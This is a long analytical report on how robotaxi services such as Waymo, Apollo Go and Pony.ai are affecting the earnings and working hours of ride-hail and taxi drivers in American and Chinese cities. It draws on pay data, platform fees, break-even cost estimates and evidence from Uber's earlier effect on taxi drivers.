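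In Austin and Phoenix, drivers earned less even though they spent slightly more of their time with passengers. The platforms must have paid them less for the work they did, since longer waits can't explain the drop. Competition from robotaxis could lower pay rates, but Austin had only about 100 Waymos at the time, probably too few to affect rates much across the city.

Cuts in incentive pay may partly explain the result in Phoenix, where incentives fell by more than 64% per trip, compared with 47.1% nationally. They don't explain Austin's result, because incentives there fell by only about 33%.

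These figures are for gross pay, before fuel and other car costs, so take-home pay may have fallen by a larger percentage. If gross pay fell 6.9% and costs stayed the same, the driver in the $20 trip would take home about $11.70 an hour instead of $13, a drop of nearly 10%.

### Why the difference may not be due to robotaxis

San Francisco's -7.9 points would measure the effect of robotaxis only if drivers' pay there would have risen by 1.0% without them, as it did nationally. Gridwise's figures can't show whether it would have.

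The comparison's starting date of July 2024 is also a problem. Robotaxis in California carried passengers for less than half a million miles a month until mid-2024 and nearly five million by September 2025, according to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*. But Earnest Analytics found that Waymo was already gaining ground in San Francisco in early 2024. If Waymo had reduced drivers' pay by July, the comparison misses that part of the effect. It could miss even more in Phoenix, where Waymo had offered driverless rides for years.

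Local events could also have affected the result. In Los Angeles, people protesting against immigration raids burned a row of Waymos in the summer of 2025, according to Quartz. The raids and protests may have kept both riders and drivers at home around the time of the July 2025 measurement.

Pay lagged the national figure in all four cities. If each city had an even chance of doing better or worse than the country, all four would lag by chance about 6% of the time. But all four are in the West or Southwest, so a regional slowdown could have affected them together. A simple check would be to calculate the same difference for cities without robotaxis, such as Chicago and Boston. If several of those also trailed the national figure by 6 or 8 points, San Francisco's figure would not be unusual.

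### Fewer trips per hour, but not much more waiting

In January, Gridwise (2026) released a study that added Atlanta and covered data through the end of 2025. In the fourth quarter, drivers in the five robotaxi cities completed 5.3% fewer trips per hour than a year earlier, compared with a 2.6% decline nationwide. The decline was steeper than the national one in four of the five cities and reached nearly 10% in Los Angeles.

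Hourly gross pay, excluding tips, fell by 3.7% in Los Angeles, 1.7% in San Francisco and 0.4% in Phoenix, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare*. Nationally it rose by 1.8%, so the three cities trailed the national change by 5.5, 3.5 and 2.2 percentage points. All three gaps were smaller than in the July comparison, and San Francisco's had more than halved, although Waymo had kept growing. Single months can be unusual, so the July figures may have exaggerated the problem.

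Trips per hour fell more in the robotaxi cities than nationally, mostly because trips took longer. Quartz interpreted the fall as evidence that drivers were waiting longer, but the figures it reports show that utilization, the share of drivers' time spent with passengers, fell by almost the same amount in the robotaxi cities (2.5%) as nationally (2.1%). Since trips per hour fell by 5.3% in the robotaxi cities, the average trip there must have taken about 3% longer. The same calculation gives an increase of about 0.5% nationally.

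Robotaxis may have taken many short city rides and left drivers with the longer ones. Waymo's passengers in California travelled an average of only 4.25 miles in the third quarter of 2026. A shift towards longer rides for drivers would also fit Gridwise's finding that pay per trip rose in most robotaxi cities, though slower traffic could produce the same pattern.

Base pay per hour, which excludes bonuses and incentives, fell in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Gross hourly pay did not fall in Austin, so extra payments must have made up the difference. Gridwise's next study found that these payments had become much more important.

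### Lower platform fees and higher bonuses

Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* compares the second quarters of 2024 and 2026 in the same five cities. The median platform fee rate fell by 17.6% in robotaxi cities and rose by 6.9% in the rest of the country. The median fee per trip fell from $2.61 to $2.25 in robotaxi cities but rose to $3.54 nationwide.

Average bonus pay in the five cities rose 186%, from $0.50 to $1.43 per trip, compared with 41% nationally. Incentive pay, which Gridwise counts separately, fell from $0.41 to $0.18. Together, the two rose from $0.91 to $1.61. The incentive cuts in the 2025 study may therefore have been partly a change in how platforms paid drivers, rather than simply a reduction in pay.

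The change was greatest in San Francisco, where the median fee rate dropped from 19.0% to 10.2% and the fee per trip from $3.10 to $1.64. The median rider paid $16.95 in both periods. Drivers earned 16% more per quarter.

The fee rates Gridwise reports are much lower than some other estimates. In a Consumer Reports test described by The Rideshare Guy, a driver in Portland kept 52% of what riders paid and Uber took 46%. Insurance and other charges may account for much of the gap between the estimates, so changes in one consistent measure over time are more informative than its level.

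### Why San Francisco drivers earned more

The most direct explanation is that Uber and Lyft gave up some of their margin to keep drivers. If drivers had left, riders would have waited longer and more of them might have switched to Waymo.

The amounts are large enough for this to work. The median fee fell by $1.46 per trip. The original $3.10 fee left $13.85 of the rider's $16.95 for the driver, insurance and public charges. If the driver received $10 to $12 of that, an extra $1.46 would raise pay per trip by 12% to 15%. This check is rough because medians don't add up exactly, and it assumes the whole saving went to drivers.

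Some of San Francisco's 16% increase would probably have happened anyway. Average gross pay per working hour rose by 7.3% nationwide, to $24.41, in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Gridwise's *Inside the Q2 2026 rideshare economy*. With the 1.0% rise a year earlier, that makes about 8% over two years, half of San Francisco's increase.

But the source of the extra pay seems to have differed between San Francisco and the country as a whole. Nationwide, Uber's average price rose by 8.8% and Lyft's by 6.2% over the latest year, which paid for higher driver earnings and higher platform fees. In San Francisco, the median price was no higher than two years before, so any increase in pay per trip had to come from the platforms' fees or from savings elsewhere. This would be expected if competition with Waymo made it hard to raise fares.

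Obi's price quotes complicate this explanation, because they rose for both Uber and Lyft in the Bay Area between the spring and winter of 2025. Both sets of figures could be right if fares fell again in 2026, or if riders avoided the higher quotes.

**California's insurance law** may have provided some of the money for bonuses or discounts. A 2025 state law sharply reduced the liability coverage required for ride-hailing. Lyft (2026) told investors in August that the change had helped to lower its insurance cost per ride. The Rideshare Guy reports that the insurance charge on drivers' fares had not shrunk, so the companies may have had savings to spend.

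But the law can't be the main reason for the lower fees. It applies throughout California, yet the platform fee rate fell by 46.3% in San Francisco and only 3.3% in Los Angeles. The rate also fell in cities where the law doesn't apply, by 28.7% in Atlanta, 18.4% in Austin and 12.9% in Phoenix. Uber and Lyft may still have chosen to spend more of their California savings in San Francisco.

**Longer hours** could also raise quarterly earnings. Gridwise's first study found that hourly pay in San Francisco fell by 6.9% in the year to July 2025. If hours had not changed, hourly pay would have had to rise by about 25% in the second year for quarterly earnings to rise by 16% over the two years. Pay was still slightly below its year-earlier level at the end of 2025, so a rise that large seems unlikely. Drivers were probably working more hours, unless the group of drivers in the data had changed.

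Average earnings per driver can rise when lower-earning drivers quit, even if nobody who stays earns more. Suppose 50 part-time drivers earn $2,000 a quarter and 50 full-time drivers earn $8,000, for an average of $5,000. If 20 of the part-timers quit and the other drivers' earnings don't change, the average rises by 15% to $5,750, while drivers' combined ride-hail earnings fall by 8%.

Drivers who stayed would also pick up some of the departing drivers' trips, as in the models of driver exit. Without a count of active drivers in San Francisco, it isn't possible to tell how much this contributed to the 16%.

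Fuel prices also matter, because drivers' gross pay can rise while their take-home pay doesn't. The Rideshare Guy reported that Lyft introduced fuel-relief payments for drivers in March 2026, during a conflict in the Middle East. If Gridwise counted these payments, they would raise its measure of pay even if they covered only part of drivers' extra costs.

The fall in platform fees is the best-supported explanation because Gridwise measured it directly, though its data don't show why fees fell. If Uber and Lyft cut fees in response to Waymo, drivers have benefited, but the platforms can't keep making such cuts for long. Their median fee in San Francisco is $1.64 per trip, which leaves little room for further cuts unless they raise fares or reduce other costs.

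### Los Angeles

Los Angeles is a useful comparison because it has the same state pay floor and insurance law as San Francisco. Waymo also had about 15% of bookings in both cities in June 2026. But drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to the Gridwise analysis reported by Tidmarsh. Platforms there have barely reduced their fee rate.

Total earnings can fall simply because drivers work fewer hours, even if their hourly pay stays the same. But Gridwise's earlier studies found that hourly pay in Los Angeles had fallen too. The contrast with San Francisco suggests that how platforms respond may matter as much as how many trips robotaxis take, although two cities are too few to test this.

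Only 5% of Los Angeles County residents had used an autonomous ride-hailing service, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026), which reports a survey of 1,280 people between February and May 2026. This doesn't rule out an effect on drivers, because a small group of frequent riders can account for a large share of trips and Waymo covers only a small part of the county.

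The size of the drop is a better reason for caution about attributing it all to robotaxis. At the end of 2025, trips per hour in Los Angeles had fallen by about seven percentage points more than nationally. Waymo could cause a loss of about that size with a 15% market share if half its rides replaced human-driven trips and no drivers quit. Its share was probably lower in 2025, so to explain the whole gap, well over half its rides would have had to replace human-driven trips. YipitData's study of Waymo riders found little sign of replacement on that scale, at least among Uber users. Robotaxis more likely account for part of the drop.

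### What drivers and companies report

Drivers report much larger losses than Gridwise does. Some experienced drivers in Austin told The Rideshare Guy that their earnings had fallen by 30% to 40% in a year, and almost all of those interviewed saw Waymo's arrival as the turning point. In Atlanta, drivers said their earnings had halved (Dukes, 2026, *Uber drivers in Atlanta report earnings slashed in half due to AI vehicles*).

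Both the drivers and Gridwise could be right. Suppose 10% of a city's drivers worked mainly in the area Waymo now serves and lost 35% of their earnings, while everyone else lost 2%. The average loss would be 5.3%. Drivers who have lost the most are also more likely to speak to reporters. And total earnings can fall by more than hourly pay if drivers work fewer hours.

The Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union says its members have had lower pay, longer waits and fewer trips since Waymo started there in June 2025. Liza Ramsey, who spoke for the union before the city council, acknowledged in Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026) that it has no combined data to support this. Members share screenshots of their earnings in a WhatsApp group. Ramsey said that higher fuel, insurance and maintenance costs could also be partly to blame.

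Drivers protested against Waymo in San Francisco in January 2026, according to *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026). *California rideshare drivers join counterparts in unionization push* (Buhl, 2026) reports that drivers organizing in California also cited low pay, rising fuel prices and a lack of clear information about how the companies calculate their pay.

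Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, says human drivers on Uber in Atlanta and Austin are "making more money". Gridwise's data give this some support, because neither city was among the three where hourly gross pay fell in late 2025, and Atlanta's platform fee rate dropped from 18.4% to 13.1% over two years.

Khosrowshahi also said that Uber was recruiting fewer drivers in both cities, partly to protect the earnings of existing drivers. This could well work, but earnings data won't include the people who would have signed up and now can't.

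Lyft argues that robotaxis enlarge the market. Lyft (2026) reported in February that its rides in the San Francisco region had grown by almost 10% in the fourth quarter of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, its rides within the city's robotaxi service area were up by about 20% on a year earlier, the strongest growth in any of its markets with robotaxis. This is good evidence that Waymo hasn't driven Lyft out of the places where Waymo operates.

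Like Uber's growth, Lyft's doesn't show that drivers are doing well, because their hours may have grown as fast as the rides. Lyft was also spending more on rider discounts, and the World Cup and cheaper insurance helped its business in the same quarter. Some of its new rides may have come from Uber.

### How many drivers are there?

Measuring lost work requires counting drivers and their hours, but public data on both are poor because most drivers are self-employed. The monthly federal payroll survey excludes the self-employed, and companies don't generally report contractors' earnings to state unemployment insurance systems.

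The Census Bureau uses tax records to count self-employed businesses by industry and county, but it publishes the figures long after the year they describe. A driver who cuts back from 40 hours a week to five can still count as one business. These data could eventually show a large fall in the number of drivers, but not a gradual loss of hours.

Lyft says that its driver hours nearly doubled between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, while its number of active riders grew by almost 50%. Those figures are companywide, and each rider may have taken more rides. Still, growth in the number of people driving, rather than robotaxis, may explain some of the fall in trips per hour.

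The number of drivers a robotaxi replaces is also uncertain. Sergio Avedian, who writes for The Rideshare Guy, told the student newspaper The Urban Legend that each one replaces three or four drivers because it can operate 22 hours a day (*Waymo, Uber and the new job market on the road*, 2026). Judging by rides per day in California, a Waymo does the work of about one and a half drivers, but it replaces fewer if some of its riders would not otherwise have used ride-hailing.

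For now, it is hard to find official driver counts for comparing robotaxi cities before and after Waymo arrived, or academic estimates of Waymo's effect on American drivers' earnings. In September 2026, California's labour relations board recognized the Gig Workers Union as the representative of Uber and Lyft drivers (Leathley, 2026, *California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official*). Recognition may put the union in a better position to ask the companies for records of hours and pay.

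### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would follow individual drivers before and after robotaxis reached the areas where they worked. It would need records of every trip on both Uber and Lyft, because a driver who moves from one app to the other hasn't left the business. The basic model would be:

driver's weekly earnings = driver's usual earnings + citywide change that week + *β* × exposure × robotaxi rides + other influences

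Exposure is the share of a driver's earlier trips that began inside the area robotaxis later served. *β* measures how much more earnings change for highly exposed drivers than for others in the same city. Comparing drivers within a city removes the effects of a statewide insurance law or a citywide rise in fares, as long as these affect both groups equally.

Suppose one driver works mostly downtown and another works in the suburbs. After Waymo opens downtown, the first earns $80 a week less. The second earns $20 less because displaced drivers start looking for trips there. Comparing the two would put the downtown driver's loss at only $60, so researchers would also have to compare the whole city with cities that have no robotaxis.

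Waymo has opened its service areas at different times, so researchers can make repeated comparisons. They should compare each newly served area with places that do not yet have robotaxis. Areas that Waymo has served for a year would be a poor comparison because drivers there may still be adjusting.

However, Waymo doesn't choose its areas at random. It may expand where demand is already growing, which would hide some of the damage to drivers. Its two-month pause in freeway driving in 2026 could help separate Waymo's effect from that of local growth. Waymo presumably gave up some longer trips during the pause. If drivers' earnings on those routes rose during that time and fell afterwards, local growth would be an unlikely explanation.

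The study would also have to keep drivers in the data after they quit, with ride-hail earnings of zero, and add new drivers as they join. Otherwise it could find the same misleading 15% increase as in the example where part-time drivers quit. Tax records could show what those who left earned elsewhere. The main results should include total payments to drivers, the number of drivers, their hours and their pay after car costs.

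The platforms already have most of these records. Li and colleagues used driver hours, app openings and ride requests in their study of Lyft's pay guarantee to separate changes in driver supply from changes in demand. The same data from Uber and Lyft in San Francisco and Los Angeles would show whether drivers had fewer trips per hour because riders made fewer requests or because more people were driving.

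## What has happened to taxi and ride-hail drivers in Chinese robotaxi cities?

Drivers in many Chinese cities are earning less, but so far the main reason is probably that there are too many drivers. Robotaxis are still few compared with human-driven cars, and drivers' earnings have also fallen in a city where officials blame only oversupply. The best-known dispute over robotaxis was in Wuhan, where Baidu's service, Apollo Go, charged far less than taxis in 2024.

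### Cheap rides in Wuhan

Apollo Go started in Wuhan in August 2022 and had more than 500 cars there two years later, according to the Bangkok Post's *Baidu robotaxis draw complaints from human drivers*. A transport official cited in *Baidu’s Robotaxi Service Gathers Steam in Wuhan With Low Prices Amid Challenges* (Zhang and Zhou, 2024) put the number at 400.

Robotaxi base fares started at 4 yuan (55 cents), compared with 18 yuan for a taxi, according to a state media report cited by CNN (2024). Yicai paid 5.1 yuan for a 12-kilometre trip that would have cost 29 yuan by taxi (Zhang and Zhou). Fortune (2024) found a proportionally smaller difference, with a 10-kilometre ride costing 14 yuan, about a third of the price of a premium ride on Didi, China's largest ride-hail platform.

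Without a discount of almost 26 yuan, that 14-yuan ride would have cost about 40 yuan, roughly the same as the premium Didi ride. Wuhan's low fares therefore came mostly from Baidu's spending on promotions, not from savings on drivers. Fortune also reported, citing JPMorgan, that the service was making deep losses.

Wuhan Jianshe, a local taxi company, asked the city's transport authority to limit the use of robotaxis. It said four of its 159 taxis had stopped operating since April 2024 because of falling income. Ride-hail drivers were worried too. Liu Yi, who had started driving part-time when construction work slowed, said "Everyone will go hungry" (Wu and Wang, 2024, *China's drivers fret as robotaxis pick up pace*).

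Neither Baidu nor the city commented to Fortune. According to Business Reporter, Apollo Go said on 12 August that its fleet "complements, rather than replaces" other transport and would create jobs in areas such as monitoring and testing. The city's transport bureau reportedly called the taxi trade relatively stable, but the only source for this is *China*, an anonymous repost of news coverage.

Apollo Go was probably too small to have much effect on drivers across Wuhan. Sixth Tone reports that each Apollo Go car completed up to 20 orders a day, compared with an average of 13.2 for a ride-hail driver. At 20 orders each, 500 robotaxis would provide at most 10,000 rides a day. Wuhan had 18,000 taxis and tens of thousands of ride-hail cars, according to South China Morning Post's *In Wuhan, driverless taxis offer a peek into the future*. If only 20,000 of those ride-hail cars were working,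 and each averaged 13.2 trips, they made 264,000 trips a day. Robotaxi rides would equal less than 4% of that, before counting taxi trips.

Drivers who worked mainly in the robotaxi service area could have lost more, since it covered only about half the population. Shen and colleagues found that robotaxis took few trips from human drivers, but the robotaxis in their study cost about as much as standard rides, so the finding may not apply to cheaper ones.

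### Wuhan since 2024

Discounts continued until at least the spring of 2025. In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (Deng and He, 2026), a Wuhan passenger who rode that April recalled that Apollo Go cost 7 or 8 yuan when a taxi might cost 30. Another, who last rode in May, remembered coupons for 30% or 40% off. These are only two people's memories, but they fit the prices that reporters found in 2024. There are no comparable fares for 2026 to show whether the discounts have ended.

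Baidu planned to have 1,000 cars in Wuhan by the end of 2024, but it's unclear how many it has there now. In March 2026, dozens of them suddenly stopped in traffic and stranded passengers. Regulators then halted new robotaxi licences nationwide, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. Approvals had resumed by late July, San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*.

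Daily revenue per ride-hail car in Wuhan fell over the first five months of 2026, according to city data cited in 虎嗅网's *无人驾驶网约车终于能自己赚钱了，可困在方向盘后的几百万失业中年人怎么办？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site. The commentary doesn't give the size of the decline. Robotaxis may have contributed, but the licence freeze began during this period, so growth in the robotaxi fleet doesn't obviously explain the decline in the later months.

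### Too many drivers

Wuhan warned in May 2024 that its ride-hail market was becoming oversaturated. By August 2026, dozens of cities had issued similar warnings and some had stopped granting new vehicle permits, according to 虎嗅网's *排队等候，网约车驶向“一二三* (2026).

The table gives official figures for 2026. The figures for Shenzhen come from *Shenzhen cites risks for ride-hailing drivers amid market saturation* (Wang, 2026), those for Chongqing from *重庆发布中心城区网约车投资经营风险提示 这些方面需注意* (华龙网, 2026), those for Huizhou from *订单锐减、运力过剩！惠州网约车过半日均接单不足10单* (田, 2026), and those for Shantou from *汕头市出租汽车市场运行监测指标信息发布报告* (汕头市政府, 2026). The Guangzhou figures come from the commentary that also covers Wuhan.

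| City | Ride-hail cars with permits | Drivers with permits | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen (April) | 142,247 | 394,872 | 13.0 orders per car per day |
| Guangzhou (June) | not given | 390,400 | 108,300 drivers online per day |
| Chongqing (September) | 137,000 | 445,000, including taxi drivers | 61,000 cars taking orders per day in the centre |
| Huizhou (June) | 35,338 | 80,374 | about 15 orders per car per day |
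| Shantou (June) | 8,712 | 28,389 | 13.6 orders per car per day |

Permit counts greatly overstate how many people are driving. In Guangzhou, about 28% of drivers with permits go online on an average day. In central Chongqing, about half of the 123,000 cars with permits take orders on a given day.

Oversupply can reduce drivers' earnings even without robotaxis, as Huizhou shows. In the first half of 2026, the city gained 1,145 ride-hail cars and 3,760 licensed drivers. Orders and revenue per car fell, and drivers worked longer hours. More than half the cars averaged fewer than ten orders a day. The city's transport bureau blamed excess capacity, and 田's account of its report doesn't mention robotaxis. Revenue per street taxi rose slightly over the same period, while the number of taxis fell by 40. If people had been travelling less, taxis would probably have lost business too.

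Many Chinese drivers also have few alternatives. In a survey of more than 5,400 ride-hail drivers in 13 provinces, cited by 虎嗅网, 77% had taken up the work after losing a job. The models of driver exit therefore suggest that robotaxis could cut hourly pay more in a saturated Chinese city than in an American one where drivers can easily find other work.

Drivers also face low fares and platform commissions. On one 4.3-kilometre ride in Shaoxing, the passenger paid a fixed 10 yuan and the driver kept 7.7, according to 杭州网's *调查丨开网约车自由，是最美丽的谎言* (2026). The driver was running seven phones at once to get enough orders from different platforms.

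Nationally, robotaxis are still a tiny part of the market. China's ride-hail platforms reported 981 million orders in September 2026, or about 33 million a day (王, 2026, *网约车监管信息交互系统9月份共收到订单信息9.81亿单*). If China had 10,000 robotaxis and each made 23 trips a day, they would provide 230,000 rides, about 0.7% of daily orders.

That could change quickly. Morgan Stanley estimates that China's robotaxi fleet could reach 1 million by 2035, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). If each vehicle made 23 trips a day, the fleet's trips would equal 70% of today's ride-hail orders.

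### When a robotaxi covers its own costs

Pony.ai, one of Baidu's main rivals, says its newest robotaxis cover their costs in Guangzhou and Shenzhen. In Shenzhen, each car averages 23 orders and 338 yuan of net revenue a day, which presumably means fares after discounts and refunds, not profit. That is 14.7 yuan (about $2.20) a ride and roughly $18,400 a year per car, less than a sixth of the $118,000 estimated earlier for a Waymo.

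The car can break even on so little because it is cheap to run. Pony cut the cost of parts for this generation's self-driving equipment by 70%, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026). Insurance costs about 40% as much as for a human-driven taxi, down from about half in 2025, according to Pony's quarterly results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026).

The break-even claim in Guangzhou covers depreciation, charging, repairs, insurance, remote assistance and running the fleet on the ground. The result depends on how long the company expects its cars to last. A 200,000-yuan car costs 137 yuan a day if it loses all its value over four years, and 91 yuan a day over six. The 46-yuan difference equals 14% of a Pony robotaxi's daily revenue in Shenzhen.

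The claim excludes the costs of head-office research, starting in new cities and expanding abroad. Pony's operating expenses were $76.6 million in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 2,000 yuan per day for each of its 2,768 robotaxis, six times the Shenzhen revenue. This overstates the cost of the robotaxis, because the expenses also support Pony's driverless trucks and other products. Still, Pony made an operating loss of $68.7 million that quarter.

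Pony's robotaxi revenue is also a poor measure of how well the cars are doing. The quarter's 119 million yuan included sales of vehicles to partners as well as passengers' fares (杨, *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%*, 2026). Under these partnerships, a ride-hail platform finds the riders, a local company looks after the cars, and Pony collects a licence fee or a share of revenue (每经网, *小马智行三季度Robotaxi收入占比首度逼近四成，经营杠杆效应逐步显现*, 2026). Pony needs less capital to grow this way, but whoever buys the cars still has to recover their cost from fares.

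WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles in 13 countries by the end of July 2026. 红星资本局's *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026) reports that its revenue rose 88% in the third quarter, to 322 million yuan, but that it was still losing money. Baidu's Apollo Go operated in 30 cities by October. Zhang and Zhou put the cost of each Apollo Go vehicle at 200,000 yuan in 2024, about $27,500 at the time, and report that Baidu was aiming to break even in Wuhan. It isn't clear whether it has, and neither Baidu nor WeRide appears to have published recent per-car earnings figures as detailed as Pony's.

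### The break-even wage in China

Cheap robotaxis lower the break-even wage, the hourly pay at which a human-driven car and a robotaxi cost the same. But Chinese drivers earn much less than American ones, so replacing them with robotaxis saves less.

A robotaxi that costs 200,000 yuan, lasts four years and drives 80,000 kilometres a year, with a passenger aboard for 52% of them, would cost 2.84 yuan per passenger kilometre. This assumes 40,000 yuan a year for insurance, staff and depots, and 0.35 yuan a kilometre for charging and wear. These running costs are illustrative, but the total, including the purchase price, is 323 yuan a day, close to the 338 yuan that Pony's Shenzhen cars bring in.

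If a human driver covers Shantou's official average of 150 kilometres a day, and we assume eight hours of work, a passenger aboard for 60% of the distance and car costs of 0.80 yuan a kilometre, the human-driven car costs the same as a robotaxi at a wage of about 17 yuan ($2.50) an hour. Ride-hail cars in Shantou take in 236 yuan a day, which leaves the driver at most 14.5 yuan an hour after car costs. The human-driven car is therefore slightly cheaper, and the gap is larger if the 236 yuan includes the platform's commission.

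In Huizhou, cars take in more money (298 yuan a day) over a shorter distance (132 kilometres). A robotaxi with the same costs could carry those passengers for about 225 yuan, a quarter less. Robotaxis are probably also cheaper than drivers in Guangzhou and Shenzhen if drivers there earn more than in smaller cities.

The next table changes only the price of the robotaxi. The most expensive one costs about as much as the estimate for Waymo's Ojai.

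| Price of the robotaxi | Cost per passenger kilometre | Break-even wage per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 670,000 yuan ($100,000) | 5.66 yuan | 49 yuan |
| 200,000 yuan | 2.84 yuan | 17 yuan |
| 100,000 yuan | 2.24 yuan | 10 yuan |

A robotaxi at the Ojai's price could not compete with a Shantou driver on cost. At 200,000 yuan it nearly could, and at 100,000 yuan it would be cheaper. Passengers paid 0.4 to 1.4 yuan a kilometre for Apollo Go's discounted rides in Wuhan, well below the estimated cost per kilometre of the cheapest car in the table.

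Low pay therefore gives Chinese drivers some protection from robotaxis, but many already find the pay too low. In a 2025 survey cited by 虎嗅网, 38% of drivers said they planned to change occupations.

### What governments have done

The central government had taken no public position on the complaints from Wuhan's drivers in July 2024, according to MLex (2024), which noted that the government might prioritise competing with the United States in self-driving technology. The government's main restriction on robotaxis since then, the 2026 licence freeze, was prompted by a breakdown on the roads rather than by lost jobs.

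Regulators have done more about fares and commissions on human-driven rides. In February 2026, the transport ministry announced that regulators had summoned the ride-hailing service of the map app Amap (also known as Gaode), partly for holding down fares (Xinhua's *Chinese regulator summons Amap's ride-hailing service over management issues* (2026)). Amap's prices affect drivers on many smaller platforms.

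The same month, Nanjing began requiring platforms to show, after each trip, what the rider paid, what the driver received and what share the platform took. Platforms there can't force drivers to accept discounted or fixed-price orders, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). The city's transport bureau, labour bureau and trade union federation jointly issued detailed rules in May (南京市交通运输局, *南京市网络预约出租汽车经营服务管理实施细则*, 2026).

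But Nanjing also dropped its requirement that drivers have local household registration or a residence permit (Internet Info Agency, 2026). That helps migrants who need work but could leave existing drivers with fewer orders each.

Other cities are trying to limit the number of cars. Chongqing warns people that the market is saturated before they buy or rent a car, and says it will cancel the permits of cars that go more than 180 days without an order. In August, Shanghai called in the heads of 24 platforms to launch a campaign on the number of cars, prices and data, according to Internet Info Agency (2026).

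These measures could raise drivers' earnings, but they don't limit the number of robotaxi trips or help drivers who lose work to robotaxis. The October commentary on 虎嗅网 called for public assessments of how robotaxis would affect employment, and for operators to help pay for drivers to move into other jobs. No national or city programme of that kind was evident by late 2026.

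## What becomes of drivers who lose work, and what jobs appear?

Most American ride-hail drivers probably have other income, so robotaxis are more likely to reduce their working hours than to take away their whole income. Full-time drivers have more to lose. Robotaxis also create jobs, mainly in depots and remote assistance, but probably fewer than they replace, unless most robotaxi rides are trips that human drivers wouldn't have provided.

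### Who drives

*Shared Roadways* (Truslow and Higgins, 2026) cites a 2015 survey of Uber drivers in which 52% had a full-time job elsewhere, 14% had a part-time one, and about a third had no other job. More than half drove less than 15 hours a week, and only 17% drove 35 hours or more. The survey is old, but newer figures of this kind are hard to find.

Full-time drivers are about a sixth of all drivers, but they would work about 40% of the hours if they averaged 45 hours a week, those driving under 15 hours averaged 8, and everyone else averaged 24 (illustrative figures). Truslow and Higgins expect robotaxis to hurt full-timers most, since part-timers mostly drive at busy times.

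Tax records give a more complete picture, though only up to 2016. *Driving the Gig Economy* (Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2024, revised November 2025) uses them to study self-employed drivers in the taxi and limousine industry, including those who worked for Uber and Lyft. Of the people who started driving in 2016, 75% also earned wages from an employer that year, compared with 52% of those who started in 2013. The 2016 group made an average of $2,110 from driving after expenses, though most drove for only part of the year.

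The share of new drivers born outside the United States fell from 69% to 42% over the same three years. The share was above 69% among people already driving before Uber spread. Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2023), in *Shifting, Not Shrinking*, note that immigrants and members of racial minorities often drive because they can't get full-time wage work. The Irish Times' *Robotaxis are coming for important jobs and immigrants will bear the brunt* (2026) makes a similar argument about London, where nearly 15,000 people drive black cabs and 105,000 drive private-hire cars.

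A car loan makes a loss of income harder to absorb. Suppose a full-time driver clears $2,600 a month and pays $500 towards the car. If robotaxis cut that income by 20%, the driver has $1,580 left after the car payment instead of $2,100, a drop of about 25%. Selling the car would end the payments, but the driver would then have no car to work with. It isn't clear how many drivers owe money on their cars.

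Drivers seldom qualify for unemployment insurance because they are contractors. A driver who also has a salaried job can usually claim if that job ends, but not for lost driving income.

### Why lost work is hard to see

If 1,000 drivers each go from 20 hours a week to 16, the lost hours equal 100 full-time jobs. But nobody has laid them off, and the unemployment rate stays the same. Drivers in Los Angeles are already working less overall, as Tidmarsh reported.

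The government's monthly household survey measures self-employed driving poorly. Abraham and colleagues report that it captured little of the growth in this work that shows up in tax records, so it could easily miss a decline too.

Tax data also have gaps. The Census Bureau's figures leave out most people who take in less than $1,000 a year. From 2017, many large platforms stopped their voluntary reporting of payments to drivers who took in less than $20,000, which is one reason the study ends in 2016.

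### What Uber did to taxi drivers

Uber's arrival is the closest precedent with good data. Abraham and colleagues compared cities that Uber entered in different years and followed people who were already working as drivers in 2009 and 2010. They split these drivers into two roughly equal groups, above and below $12,000 in yearly earnings after expenses (in 2015 dollars).

The table shows the estimated effects four years after Uber's arrival. The earnings columns cover only people who were still driving, for either a taxi company or Uber.

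| City | Low earners' added chance of quitting in a year | Low earners' yearly earnings | High earners' yearly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on the number of taxis | 6.6 points | About $600 lower | About $1,200 lower |
| Limit on taxis, except New York | About 4.4 points | No loss | About $400 lower |
| New York | About 1.3 points | Slightly higher | Slightly higher |

High-earning taxi drivers were no more likely to quit after Uber arrived. NBER's *Rideshare Entry and Taxi Industry Employment* (2024), which summarises an earlier version of the study, reports that few of the low earners who quit took other jobs. Some may have retired, but the finding is still a reason to doubt models that assume every driver who leaves can earn as much elsewhere.

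The $1,200 loss was almost 7% of what high earners earned from driving in 2010. Drivers may have limited their losses by working longer. Abraham and colleagues estimated from reported expenses, a crude guide to mileage, that drivers in cities without taxi limits drove about 80 more miles a week. At 15 miles an hour, that is more than five extra hours, so hourly pay probably fell by more than yearly earnings did.

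It isn't certain why drivers lost less in cities that limited taxis. The limits may have left many people unable to get a cab, in which case Uber would have served more new demand there. New York also required Uber drivers to take 24 hours of classes, pass a drug test and have a medical exam, which probably slowed their arrival.

An earlier study, *Drivers of Disruption?* by Berger, Chen and Frey (2018), used household survey data to estimate Uber's effect on taxi drivers' wages and employment in the 50 largest metropolitan areas. Abraham and colleagues argue that it can't show what happened to existing taxi drivers. Its estimates for all drivers include people who started driving after Uber arrived, and its estimates for wage earners leave out the self-employed, who were most of the industry's drivers in 2010 (about 163,000, compared with about 42,000 on payrolls).

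Yearly earnings also don't include losses on taxi licences (medallions). Owners had considered medallions a safe investment, and many had borrowed to buy one. Medallions lost much of their value as Uber grew, and by 2017 New York owners were struggling with the debt. A driver there could have earned slightly more, as in the table, and still been in serious financial trouble.

### How robotaxis differ from Uber

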